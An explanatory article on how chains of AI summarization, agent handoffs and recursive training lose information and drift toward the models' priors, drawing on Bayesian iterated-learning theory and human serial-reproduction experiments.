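# Drift toward model priors in chains of AI summarization, delegation and distillation

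## What does it mean for a chain of AI models to drift toward a prior?

AI systems increasingly work on text that other AI systems wrote. One model summarizes a document, a second paraphrases the summary, and a developer trains a third on text that earlier models produced. Together they form a transmission chain, a sequence in which each member receives only what the previous member produced, as in the game of telephone. Content rarely reaches the end of a chain unchanged. On one account, the chain only loses information, while on the other it pulls content toward the models' prior, which is what they expected before they read the message.

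In an example from *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a radiologist sees extra empty space behind the breastbone on a chest X-ray and writes that chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), among other diagnoses, might explain it. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased this and attributed the empty space to COPD outright. Suppose a second model then condenses the paraphrase for a referral letter. It receives only the paraphrase, so it has no hedge to preserve. Suppose too that the letter goes into the patient's file, and some years later a hospital uses its files to train a third model to draft reports.

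The last step could happen in practice. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* that 31.5% of US hospitals had already put generative AI into clinical workflows by 2024, and that its output enters the datasets used to train later models. They simulated an extreme version in which each generation of a model learned only from the previous generation's reports. By the fourth such generation, masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in their sample of generated reports.

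The model at the start of this pipeline left out a "might". It is hard to tell from the output whether it dropped a word or replaced an unusual sentence with a more typical one, and the difference matters for every later step.

### Models, prompts and agents

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, appends it and repeats. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, which developers set by training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the network learns patterns from an enormous and varied body of material. In post-training, developers refine the network, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrower dataset)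 or by rewarding answers that people prefer. Ordinary use of the finished model does not change its weights.

The prompt is the text, including instructions, that a user or program gives the model. The context window is the amount of text the model can draw on at once. The *Glossary* published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes it as a kind of "working memory". If a fact has left the window and training never put it into the weights, the model cannot use it.

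Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At low temperature, the model sticks to the most probable wording. The evidence is mixed on whether this strengthens any pull toward typical phrasing. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 model-written summaries with their scientific originals and found broad, unqualified conclusions 76% less likely at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found the opposite for expressed certainty, which models altered 9 to 20% more often when they always took the most probable token.

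An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a browser, file system or memory store, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

### Relays, handoffs and training

In a relay, models with fixed weights pass text to one another. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, write one step as

*s*ₜ₊₁ ~ *T*(*s*ₜ | *C*)

where *s*ₜ is the current text, *C* is an instruction that never changes, and *T* is the model, which draws the next text at random from the distribution that *s*ₜ and *C* determine. Each model starts fresh, so the text is the chain's only memory. In principle models could exchange their internal activations instead, but *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), a study of message formats in relays, points out that this requires access to the inside of every model. Pipelines that join products from several companies do not have such access,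 and so they use text.

Handoffs and context compaction occur in the middle of a task. In a handoff, one agent passes unfinished work to another, usually with a short written note. In compaction, an agent replaces its long working record with a summary and continues from that. Both are routine. A developer guide from Anthropic lists compaction among its main techniques for long tasks, partly because models recall details less accurately as the context window fills, well before they reach its limit. Besides the note, the receiving agent often has other sources, such as the files, the code or the user's original request, which it can check if it thinks to. A model in a relay cannot do this. But an omission from a handoff note can do more damage than one from a news summary, because the next agent acts on what it reads.

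A model trained on another model's output stores the message in its weights. In distillation, developers train one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). Some have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In recursive training, each generation learns from text that the previous one produced. In a relay, the models' expectations stay fixed while the text changes. Recursive training can also change the expectations from one generation to the next, so "toward the prior" doesn't name a fixed destination unless one specifies whose prior, and when. He and colleagues removed part of this difficulty by resetting every generation to the same pre-trained weights before training it, which many other designs don't do.

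### Loss, drift and convergence

Loss is content in the source that is missing later in the chain. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote a 195-word news story about a city renovating its libraries, marked 26 details in it, and sent it through 100 successive copies of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. On average, 8.8 of the details survived. The city's name survived every time, while hedged phrases typically lasted about one step.

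Drift is change in a consistent direction. To detect it one needs a scale and a sign. Belem and colleagues define the change in a text's expressed certainty as

δ = *c*(rewritten text) − *c*(original text)

and count how often δ comes out positive and how often negative. If a model simply made random errors, the two counts should be similar. On repeated paraphrases of radiology sentences they came apart. One rewrite by Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences, and after five rewrites the figure was 40%, while the share of sentences that had become less certain stayed roughly flat.

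Convergence means that chains with different starting points end in the same place. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short passage on artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absurdly sure. The versions scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps, all ten averaged close to 4.4, and the gap between the highest and lowest had shrunk from 4.81 points to 0.60.

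A small piece of algebra keeps drift and convergence apart. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured properties of texts such as length and positivity before and after 50 retellings, and fitted a straight line:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

If *s* equals 1 and *I* is positive, every text rises by the same amount, so the texts drift without converging. If *s* lies between 0 and 1, the texts draw closer together, and further chains of the same kind would bring them toward the point *I*/(1 − *s*). For example, if *I* = 3 and *s* = 0.5, texts that begin at 2 and 10 finish the first chain at 4 and 8 and the second at 5 and 7, and would approach 6 with further chains. Perez and colleagues call that point an attractor and use 1 − *s* as a measure of its strength.

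In the same example, an experimenter who tested only one text could easily mistake one pattern for the other, reporting upward drift from the text that began at 2 or downward drift from the text that began at 10. A finding of drift therefore depends on the choice of starting texts. Belem and colleagues checked for this by sorting their sources by certainty. After a single rewrite, most models had strengthened 25 to 30% of the uncertain radiology sentences and weakened fewer than 16% of the certain ones. The imbalance is therefore real, but either a general upward push or an attractor on the confident side of the scale would produce it.

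Some chains may never settle into a stable state, at least within the lengths tried so far. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), models edited documents over 100 successive interactions. The damage accumulated more slowly in the second half but did not level off for any model, and new errors kept appearing even when the tasks repeated.

### Why a shorter text proves little

If a faulty photocopier cuts the last line of text off every page, making copies of copies eventually turns every document into a blank sheet. The copies lose information, get shorter and converge perfectly, even though the photocopier has no prior. The term "attractor" describes only where chains go and leaves the cause open.

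Much of what happens in AI relays could be of this sort. The library story shrank from 195 words to about 50, which Ghafouri and Ferrara describe as compression without substitution because the models deleted material without putting generic material in its place. Some of the shortening was compliance, since the instruction asked each model to share "the important parts". Relays do not always shorten texts. When Perez and colleagues asked models to rephrase, take inspiration from or continue a text, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-4o mini made them longer.

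Deletion can also change a claim, which makes the problem worse. Removing "might" makes a sentence more certain, and removing "in 75% of patients" turns a finding about a sample into one about everyone. Peters and Chin-Yee found that model-written summaries of medical articles were nearly five times as likely as expert-written ones to contain such broad conclusions, and cutting qualifiers could explain much of that difference. It might also explain some of the convergence on the sweetener passages, since deleting both "tentative" and "absolute" leaves a plain statement in the middle. Ghafouri and Ferrara think the models also added hedges to overconfident texts, which deletion cannot do, but they measured only an overall score for each text. Belem and colleagues compared rewrites of matched length and found that length did not fully explain the rise in certainty.

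Missing words alone therefore don't show a pull toward a prior. The evidence is stronger if content appears that the source never had, or if texts that start on opposite sides of the endpoint both move toward it. The strongest evidence would be a successful prediction of where a model's chains end, based on a separate measurement of its prior.

### What "prior" can mean

The exact sense comes from Bayesian statistics. A prior is a probability distribution *p*(*h*) over hypotheses, which a learner holds before seeing the data *d*. Bayes' rule combines it with the likelihood *p*(*d* | *h*), the probability of those data if the hypothesis were true:

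*p*(*h* | *d*) ∝ *p*(*d* | *h*) *p*(*h*)

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, illustrate the idea of a prior with lifespans. Suppose a model is asked how long a man will live, given only his present age. His age rules out any shorter life, but the rest of the answer has to come from the model's prior, which is its background knowledge about how long men usually live. The prior matters because, under idealized conditions, a chain of Bayesian learners who share a prior provably ends up reproducing it, whatever the first message was. Zhu and Griffiths use this result to measure GPT-4's priors.

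Writers on language models often use "prior" more loosely, to mean habits from pre-training. A model trained on a lot of science journalism may write confidently about science because that is how such articles read. This is an expectation about texts, not about the world. Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen the claims they agree with. They asked each model for its view of the scientific claims, compared the answers with the changes in certainty, and found no meaningful correlation (about −0.1). So if a prior influenced those rewrites, it probably concerned how findings usually sound and had little to do with whether the particular finding was true.

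Post-training also adds defaults. Raters may prefer decisive answers, for example, and reward a model for giving them. Perez and colleagues compared base models, which have only been pre-trained, with instruction-tuned versions and found that the tuning moved the attractors, so that texts settled at a shorter length and a higher reading difficulty. A Bayesian could count these defaults as part of the model's overall prior, but which stage of training introduced them matters to anyone who wants to fix the drift.

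The prompt also affects drift, although it is not part of the model. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a critique of social simulations that use language models, reran a telephone game in which the original instructions told 15 agents to pass a message on "as accurately as possible". Without that phrase, the message lost its meaning significantly faster, even though the model's weights were the same. A chain's endpoint therefore depends on both the model and the instruction, and results from a single prompt are not enough to call it "the model's prior". Perez and colleagues prefer to speak only of attractors, because they doubt that language models have priors in the way that people do.

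### Who reads the end of the chain

The central question is whether chains of AI models only lose information or also pull content toward what the models already expect. That content includes stated values, meaning the moral, political or practical priorities that a text or a model's answers express. The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. Longer notes and a link back to the source should help a lot if the chain is only losing information. They may help less if the models share a prior, and asking a second copy of the same model to check the result could confirm the error, since that copy has the same prior.

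People can't easily notice either problem because they usually see only the last model's output. According to Heise's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia*, answers from ChatGPT and Claude now draw on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with AI. Someone who reads such an answer is at least two models away from what people originally wrote. *Playing telephone with generative models* (2025), a paper on accessibility in data visualization, describes this position as "verification disability", because the receiver cannot check the message, and "compelled reliance", because the receiver has to trust whoever passed it on.

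Readers can't tell from the quality of the prose that a text has drifted. When Ghafouri and Ferrara showed people texts that had been through 100 relays, the readers rated them as more credible and more polished than the originals, but remembered fewer of the facts.

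## Why should repeated retelling converge on what the tellers expect?

The idea that retelling pulls a message toward the tellers' expectations is much older than language models. In 1932 the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett published experiments in serial reproduction, in which one person studied a story or picture, reproduced it from memory, and passed the reproduction to the next person to study. *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction* (Xu and Griffiths, 2010) recounts the best-known case, in which English-speaking participants passed along a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts". Participants dropped many of its supernatural details or replaced them with things familiar from English life. In another chain, people redrew an Egyptian hieroglyph that resembles an owl, and it gradually became a cat.

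Bartlett concluded that people use their cultural expectations to reconstruct memories, and that the resulting bias grows as the chain gets longer. His chains also fit other explanations, such as simple forgetting, which could remove a ghost from a story. The drawing that became a cat is better evidence, since the first participant wasn't shown a cat. But nobody had established beforehand what participants would expect a half-remembered drawing to show, so a dog would have supported the theory equally well. To test the theory, psychologists needed a prediction of where a chain should end and a message simple enough to measure along the way.

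### A chain of Bayesian learners

The prediction came from work on how languages change. People learn a language from others who learned it the same way. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) asked how this affects the language over many generations.

Each learner in the model receives some data *d*, such as a set of utterances, and works out which hypothesis *h*, here a language, produced them. The learner uses Bayes' rule to update its prior *p*(*h*) to a posterior *p*(*h* | *d*). It then samples from the posterior, which means it adopts a language at random in proportion to the posterior probabilities. If one language has a probability of 70%, the learner adopts it 70% of the time. Finally, the learner speaks by drawing new data from *p*(*d* | *h*), and the next learner receives those data.

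Since each learner receives only what the previous one produced, the next hypothesis depends on the current one and on nothing earlier. A sequence with this property is a Markov chain. The probability of moving from hypothesis *h* to hypothesis *h*′ is

*p*(*h*′ | *h*) = Σ_d *p*(*h*′ | *d*) *p*(*d* | *h*)

which adds up all the data that could lead from one to the other. Under fairly mild conditions, a Markov chain approaches the same stationary distribution from every starting point. So the question of where the languages end up becomes a question about which distribution is stationary.

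Griffiths and Kalish proved that it is the prior. Suppose that learners at some point in the chain already hold each hypothesis with its prior probability. Then the probability that the next learner adopts *h*′ is

Σ_h *p*(*h*′ | *h*) *p*(*h*) = Σ_d *p*(*h*′ | *d*) *p*(*d*) = Σ_d *p*(*d* | *h*′) *p*(*h*′) = *p*(*h*′)

The first step sums over all the speakers who might have produced the data. The second is Bayes' rule, and the last holds because the probabilities of all possible data sum to 1. The prior therefore comes out unchanged, and the calculation never uses the first message. Intuitively, the first message enters the chain only once, and every step applies the prior again.

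A chain of learners is a form of Gibbs sampler, a method statisticians use to sample from a joint distribution of two quantities when they can't draw both at once. The sampler repeatedly draws each quantity given the current value of the other, and after enough rounds its draws follow the joint distribution whatever the initial values were. In the chain, each learner draws a hypothesis given the data it receives, then draws new data given that hypothesis. Results about Gibbs samplers therefore apply to the chain, including the result that the distance from the final distribution shrinks geometrically with each step.

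"Convergence to the prior" can suggest that a chain comes to rest, which is wrong here. Individual chains keep moving from one hypothesis to another indefinitely. What settles is how often each hypothesis turns up across many chains, or over a very long stretch of one. And someone who sees only the messages does not see the prior directly. The messages settle into what statisticians call the prior predictive distribution,

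*p*(*d*) = Σ_h *p*(*d* | *h*) *p*(*h*)

which is the mix of messages that would result from picking hypotheses out of the prior and letting someone express them. If the tellers express themselves noisily, the messages will vary more than their expectations do.

### A caveat that comes and goes

The smallest example in Griffiths and Kalish has only two languages, which agree about how to describe some objects. An utterance about one of those objects doesn't help a learner tell the languages apart, so the learner has to rely on the prior.

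Suppose clerks copy a medical finding from one another by hand, and one copy in five has a smudge where a caveat would be. Clerks with a clean copy reproduce it exactly, while those with a smudged copy have to guess. In their experience, a quarter of such findings carry a caveat, so they write a caveat 25% of the time. At each step, an existing caveat therefore disappears with probability 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, and one appears where there was none with probability 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

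In the long run the losses and additions have to balance. If π is the share of chains with the caveat, then 0.15π = 0.05(1 − π), and so

π = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15) = 0.25

The final probability of 25% is the clerks' prior. The speed of convergence depends on the chain's second eigenvalue, which for a chain with two states is 1 minus both switching probabilities, here 1 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.8. Each step therefore shrinks the gap between the current probability and 25% to 80% of its previous size. The table below gives the probability that the caveat is present in this chain and in one where clerks still drop it with probability 0.15 but never add it.

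| Steps | Starts with the caveat | Starts without it | Starts with it, and nobody adds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 85% | 5% | 85% |
| 5 | 50% | 17% | 44% |
| 10 | 33% | 22% | 20% |
| 20 | 26% | 25% | 4% |

The last column shows pure loss. The caveat cannot return once it has gone, so its absence is a sink, a state that a chain can enter but never leave. For the first five steps, this column looks much like the first column. Only chains that start without the caveat can be used to tell the two apart early, because under pure loss they would never gain it.

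Loss and drift can be parts of one process. A smudge destroys information, and the clerk's prior determines what replaces it. Without smudges, the finding would never change, however firmly the clerks believed that such findings rarely need caveats. Griffiths and Kalish note the same exception to their theorem, which is that the chain stays wherever it began if two languages have nothing in common and speakers make no errors.

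More smudges would speed up convergence, but the caveat's survival rate would still settle at 25%. If two copies in five were smudged, each step would shrink the gap to 60% of its previous size, and after five steps the caveat would survive in 31% of chains instead of 50%. Vague messages have the same effect as smudged ones, since they leave more for the reader to fill in.

Fuller messages therefore slow the convergence. Griffiths and Kalish simulated chains with 260 possible languages, of which 4 were compositional (parts of a word matched parts of its meaning) and 256 had arbitrary words. Each learner saw between 1 and 10 examples. With more examples, the same language tended to persist through more successive learners. Over 10,000 steps, however, each language appeared about as often as its prior probability implied, whether learners had seen few examples or many. In any chain that meets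 the theorem's assumptions, a longer note would likewise delay the drift toward the prior but not prevent it.

### Retelling a quantity

Many properties of a message are matters of degree, such as its length or how confident it sounds. Xu and Griffiths worked out the theory for a single quantity of this kind. They assumed that people's prior for the quantity is a bell curve with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², and that perception adds random error with variance σₓ². A Bayesian's reconstruction is then a compromise between the value seen and the prior mean, and the chain follows

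*x*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − λ)μ₀ + λ*x*ₙ + noise, with λ = 1 / (1 + σₓ²/σ₀²)

Suppose the tellers expect a value around 5, with a standard deviation of 2, and their perception has an error of 1. Then λ = 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. A message that starts at 9 has an expected value of 8.2 after one retelling, about 6.3 after five and 5.4 after ten. One that starts at 1 has an expected value of about 3.7 after five retellings and 4.6 after ten. Noise scatters individual chains around 5 with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so a single chain could easily be at 7 after ten retellings, and it takes many chains to see the pattern.

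Perez and colleagues fitted this same straight line to their retold texts. If the tellers are Bayesians of this kind, the attractor is the mean of their prior. But an attractor can have other causes, so finding one doesn't show that the tellers are Bayesians of this kind.

λ also determines the speed. Xu and Griffiths, in *How memory biases affect information transmission*, a shorter version of the work, explain that people with noisier perception put less trust in the particular value they saw. If perceptual error were as large as the spread of the prior, λ would fall to 0.5 and the message that began at 9 would be near 5.1 after five retellings. A vaguer prior has the opposite effect, since people who hardly know what to expect rely more on what they saw. None of this requires anyone to reason badly. Somebody who caught only a glimpse of an object will usually estimate its size better by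 leaning on experience. But the same correction, repeated by one person after another, gradually erases the original value.

The theorem assumes that all learners share the same prior, produce messages in the same way, and know how messages are produced. It also assumes that each learner receives only the previous learner's output, though a large population in which everyone learns from one randomly chosen member has the same equilibrium. Learners who always choose the most probable hypothesis, or who receive fresh evidence from outside the chain, can end up somewhere other than the prior.

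Griffiths and Kalish also use "prior" broadly, to mean everything that makes a hypothesis easier to adopt, including memory limits and experience in unrelated areas. Under this definition, almost any endpoint could be called a prior after the fact, so a real test has to fix or measure the prior separately.

### Tests with people

Xu and Griffiths used training to set what participants expected. They told Berkeley undergraduates that they were starting work at a fish farm, and taught them to distinguish farm fish from ocean fish by width. The farm fish averaged 3.66 cm for one group and 4.72 cm for the other. In the memory task that followed, each participant saw a fish for half a second, then adjusted a second fish until its width seemed to match. The next participant saw the adjusted fish. In each group, 120 such chains ran in parallel through 18 people. Both groups' chains began with the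 same widths, spread evenly from 2.63 to 5.75 cm.

The first participants in the two groups produced nearly identical averages, 4.22 and 4.21 cm. By the eighteenth participant, the averages were 3.20 cm in the group trained on narrower fish and 3.68 cm in the other. The groups had started from identical messages and diverged in the predicted direction. But both finished well below the widths they had learned, and the group trained on wider fish (4.72 cm) ended almost exactly where the theory predicted the other group would.

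In a second experiment, people received their own earlier answers, mixed with other trials so that they wouldn't notice. The two groups' averages were 3.32 and 4.01 cm. Xu and Griffiths excluded participants whose three chains started far apart and did not meet, so this experiment is weak evidence that chains converge, though the difference between the groups does not depend on that exclusion.

Xu and Griffiths suspected that people already expected fish to be narrower than the ones in the training. They ran the task again with no training, and in the 28 participants they analyzed, the chains settled around 3.54 cm. Chains that began at 2.63 cm rose in all but two people, so the chains weren't all drifting downward. A blend of this earlier expectation and the training could explain why the 4.72 cm group ended so low. It doesn't explain the 3.66 cm group, because 3.20 and 3.32 cm are both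 lower than any blend of 3.54 and 3.66 cm. Chance differences between the samples might account for the rest, or people may have seen the briefly flashed fish as slightly narrower than they were. Either way, the experiments support the theory's prediction about direction better than its prediction about exact values.

A fourth experiment provides modest evidence against the idea that people simply drift toward the middle of whatever range they have seen. Participants learned that fish of one color averaged 3.66 cm in width and fish of another averaged 4.72 cm. They then reproduced the widths of gray fish, supposedly glimpsed in the dark. Drift toward the middle would produce a single cluster of widths, but for 18 of 34 participants, two clusters fitted the answers significantly better than one. When the colors were visible, this was true of 34 out of 35.

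Xu and Griffiths cite an earlier experiment on iterated learning of functions as further confirmation. It relied on a bias psychologists had already measured by other means, which is that people most easily learn relationships in which one quantity rises in a straight line with another. The participants were 288 students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, arranged in 32 chains of nine. Each student saw 50 examples pairing the width of one bar with the height of another, then predicted the heights for 50 widths. Those predictions became the next student's examples. The first student in each chain saw examples drawn from a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairings.

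Of the 32 chains, 28 ended at a rising line. Eight of those had started with one, so 20 of the 24 chains that started elsewhere moved to it. Three others settled on a falling line, and one had not settled after nine students. The chains that began with random pairings best distinguish drift from loss. Their source contained no relationship to keep or lose, so the students must have supplied the line themselves. The falling lines are compatible with the theory if people's prior gives such lines a little weight, but 32 chains of nine students are too few to measure that weight.

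Langlois, Jacoby and colleagues (2021), in *Serial reproduction reveals the geometry of visuospatial representations*, ran chains on a far larger scale, with 9,202 participants in 85 online experiments. A dot appeared on a picture for a second, and after another second the participant marked where it had been. The next person saw the dot at the marked position. Each picture had roughly 500 chains of 20 steps, starting from random points. On simple shapes such as triangles, the dots gathered near the edges and corners. Their positions did not differ significantly from a random scatter after one person, but they did from the second person onward. A bias too small to detect in one retelling can therefore become clear within a few steps.

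Langlois and colleagues also tested two of the theorem's assumptions. They ran chains within single individuals to see whether people shared a prior, and got similar but noisier maps. They inserted extra trials with dots in random places to see whether people responded only to the latest dot, and this made no significant difference.

It is less clear whether the dots ended up where people *expected* them. People might expect nothing in particular but remember positions more precisely near a corner. Each retelling would then move a dot far in open space but only slightly near a corner, so dots would collect at the corners over time. Langlois and colleagues tested this possibility by asking other participants to judge whether a dot had moved between two views. Participants were more accurate where the chains had ended, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.93 after correction for measurement noise.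 But random movement cannot fully explain the results, because dots that started close together moved in nearly the same direction about 2.8 times as often as they would by chance.

Their preferred model is still Bayesian, but its prior describes both where people think a dot is likely to be and how memory divides up its limited capacity. People store some regions of a picture in finer detail than others, and they lean toward those regions when they recall a position. Repeated retelling may therefore converge partly on what the tellers are good at remembering as well as on what they expect, and we cannot distinguish the two from the endpoint alone.

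*Commonality and variation in mental representations of music* (Jacoby, Polak and colleagues, 2024) instead kept the task fixed and changed the tellers, comparing 39 groups of people in 15 countries. Participants tapped along to a repeating pattern of three clicks with random spacing, and their tapping became the next pattern, for five rounds. Every group moved toward rhythms whose intervals form simple ratios, such as 1:1:2, but groups favored different ratios, often the ones common in their local music. The starting rhythms were random for every group, so they cannot explain these differences.

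Researchers have since used such chains to map people's priors about many other things. *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks* (2024) lists several, including facial features, the strength of causes, color names and the moral categories of words. These studies mostly assume that chains reveal priors and treat the endpoint as the prior, so they show that the method is useful but add little evidence for the theorem.

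Nearly all of this evidence comes from chains in which each person hears from exactly one other. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (2024) notes the common objection that people outside the laboratory usually learn from several others, often more than once. In one experiment the paper describes, information survived better when people learned once from each of two demonstrators than when they learned twice from the same one.

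## When does the theory predict a different outcome?

A chain of Bayesian learners converges to their prior if they all share that prior, each learn from one predecessor, and sample their answers in proportion to the posterior probabilities. The chain must also be able to reach any message from any other, and the amount each learner passes on must stay fixed. Real chains often break these conditions. When they do, the prior can have more influence than the theorem predicts, or part of the original message can survive indefinitely.

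### Learners who pick the likeliest answer

A learner could choose the most likely version every time instead of sampling. This gives an individual learner the best chance of being right, but it changes where the chain ends.

The clerks in the previous section have to guess when a smudge hides the place for a caveat, and they expect a caveat in a quarter of findings. If they always write the likelier version, they always leave the caveat out. Each step then removes one in five of the existing caveats, and no clerk adds any. In the long run, 0% of chains have the caveat, compared with 25% if the clerks sampled from their expectations. The result would be the same if they expected a caveat 1% or 49% of the time. It would also look the same as the output of a photocopier that drops caveats, even though the clerks' prior determines every guess. An experimenter who waited for caveats to appear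 where there were none would wrongly conclude that these clerks had no prior.

Griffiths and Kalish worked out the case of two languages. Let *s* be the probability that an utterance fits both languages equally well, and ε the small probability that a speaker makes an error. If learners always choose the likelier language, the one their prior favors ends up with a share of

[*s* + (1 − *s*)ε] / [*s* + 2(1 − *s*)ε]

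The strength of the prior is missing from this formula. With *s* = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the share is 95%, whether learners gave the favored language a prior probability of 51% or 94%. (Above 95%, one contrary utterance can't outweigh the prior, and the favored language takes over completely.)

Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, calculated how far this exaggeration can go. Their languages can be pictured as having four verbs, each taking one of four endings, which allows 256 languages. Four of these are regular, with the same ending on every verb. The learners had a slight preference for regularity, which gave those four a combined 2.3% of the prior. Sampling learners would therefore speak a regular language 2.3% of the time. Learners who picked the likeliest language did so 58% of the time if they each heard ten examples, 70% with six and 84%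 with three. The amount of data therefore affects how often these learners end up with a regular language, whereas in a sampling chain it affects only the speed of convergence.

The prior still determines which languages become most common. When Dowman and colleagues gave all 256 languages equal prior probability, none became more common than the others. But the prior often doesn't determine how much more common the favored languages become. In the lecture *Innateness and culture*, Kirby concludes from this that strong universals in human languages needn't come from strong innate constraints.

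Dowman and colleagues also made some meanings come up more often than others, and found that the common ones were more likely to keep irregular forms. In English, too, the ten most common verbs are all irregular in the past tense. Learners can work out a regular form from other examples, but they have to hear an irregular one to know it. Learners who sample also lose unexpected content sooner. The sampling clerks drop a caveat with probability 0.198 per step if they expect it in 1% of findings, 0.15 if they expect it in 25%, and 0.02 if they expect it in 90%.

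A language model at temperature zero only loosely resembles a learner who picks the most likely answer, because it picks the most likely token at each step, which may not produce the most likely text overall. If the resemblance holds even roughly, the endpoint of a temperature-zero chain is a poor indicator of how strongly the model favors one version over another.

### Different tellers and several teachers

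The theorem also assumes that everyone in the chain has the same prior, which is doubtful for people and for relays that mix several companies' models. The straight-line model from the previous section gives some idea of what to expect. Suppose half the tellers expect a value of 3 and keep a fraction λ = 0.5 of any departure from it, while the other half expect 7 and keep 0.8. If they take turns at random, the average settles at

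(0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 7) / (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 4.1

The midpoint of their expectations is 5, so the tellers who pull harder toward their own expectations have more influence on the result. This is only the simplest case. In the encyclopedia entry *Iterated Learning*, Smith (2025) calls the consequences of mixed biases an open question.

Learning from several people can have a larger effect, even if they all share a prior. *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009) simulated an infinitely large population with two possible grammars. Learners gave the first grammar a prior probability of 60%, sampled from their posteriors, and heard utterances that were wrong 5% of the time. When each learner heard three utterances from one member of the previous generation, 60% of the population ended up with the first grammar, as the theorem predicts. When the three utterances could come from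 three different people, 98.3% did. Lowering the prior to 51% reduced this only to 97.8%.

This happened because learners assumed that a mixed sample came from one speaker. Suppose two utterances support the first grammar and one supports the second. A learner who assumes they all came from a single speaker with a 5% error rate will think the first grammar 19 times as likely on this evidence, although the majority is only two to one. Each generation therefore overreacts to the previous generation's majority. More data made this worse, whereas Dowman and colleagues found that more data reduced exaggeration in their chains.

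If fewer than about 44.65% of the population began with the first grammar, the second one took over, even though it was less probable under everyone's prior. So a population of this kind can drift strongly, but its endpoint depends on its starting point. Smith suggests that learners might avoid this problem if they realized that their data could come from several speakers. Similarly, an AI system that merges several earlier summaries can treat them as independent evidence or recognize that they may share a source.

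### Chains that get stuck

Any text that a model always reproduces word for word is a sink. If a chain has only one sink and can reach it from everywhere, every starting point still leads there. If there are several sinks, the chain eventually gets stuck in one of them, and the starting point affects which one, as Griffiths and Kalish point out.

A chain can also alternate forever. Suppose there are two languages, and each learner always acquires the one the previous speaker did not use. The last learner's language then depends only on the first language and whether the number of learners is odd or even, so the learners' prior does not affect it.

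Relays at temperature zero are especially prone to such traps. If the model and instruction are fixed and no randomness remains, each text has exactly one successor. There are only finitely many texts below any given length, so a chain that stays below that length must eventually return to a text it has already produced and then repeat the same loop. Chains that start from different texts may enter separate loops and never meet.

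### Passing on more each time

Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013), in *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information*, extended the straight-line model to learners who see *m* examples of a quantity instead of one. If the examples vary around their true average with variance σₓ² and the prior has variance σ₀², each step keeps a fraction

*c* = 1 / (1 + σₓ²/(*m*σ₀²))

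of the distance from the prior mean. With σₓ = 1 and σ₀ = 2, one example gives *c* = 0.8, and half the original distance is gone after about three steps. Ten examples give *c* = 0.976, and the same loss takes about 28 steps.

They tested this with a version of the earlier bar experiment in which every chain started from a falling line. When each person saw four examples, all five chains switched to a rising line within eleven generations. When each person saw 40 examples, only two of five chains switched. Two of five also switched when people saw four examples ten times each, so repetition protected the message about as well as new information did. Each condition had only five chains, but a statistical comparison gave a probability of over 99% that chains switched faster when people saw four examples once each than in either of the other conditions.

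In all these cases, the message still disappears in the end. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, showed that it can last forever if each learner gets slightly more data than the one before. For a finite set of *n* languages, learner *t* needs at most

*m*ₜ = (4/*d*²) ln(*nt* / (ε*p*))

examples, where *p* is the prior probability of the original language and *d* measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how different it is from its closest rival. Every learner, however late in the chain, then acquires the original with a probability of at least 1 − ε. Suppose there are ten equally probable languages, *d* is 0.5, and 95% reliability is enough. The first learner would need about 122 examples, the hundredth 195 and the thousandth 232.

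This works because the chance of a mistake falls exponentially with the number of examples. If every learner gets the same number, each step adds the same risk, and a mistake becomes nearly certain over enough steps. With *m*ₜ examples, the added risk shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*², so the total stays bounded however long the chain runs.

Quantities that vary continuously are harder to preserve. Chazelle and Wang show that they can be preserved if the number of examples grows roughly linearly, or roughly logarithmically if learners pick their teachers at random. AI handoffs usually do the opposite, because agents write notes in order to pass on less. A wordier note would not necessarily help, because the proof is about independent examples of the original, and extra words don't add any.

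### Evidence from outside the chain

Learners often see the things that a message describes as well as the message. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, considered languages that carry assumptions about which events are common, so that seeing the events is already evidence about the language. If each learner sees a representative sample, the chain settles at approximately

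π(*h*) = Σₓ *P*(*h* | *x*) *Q*(*x*)

where *Q*(*x*) is the probability that the world presents the events *x*. In other words, learners end up with the beliefs they would have formed, on average, if they had seen the world and heard nothing from their predecessors. The first message still drops out. Evidence about the world moves the endpoint without preserving what anyone originally said.

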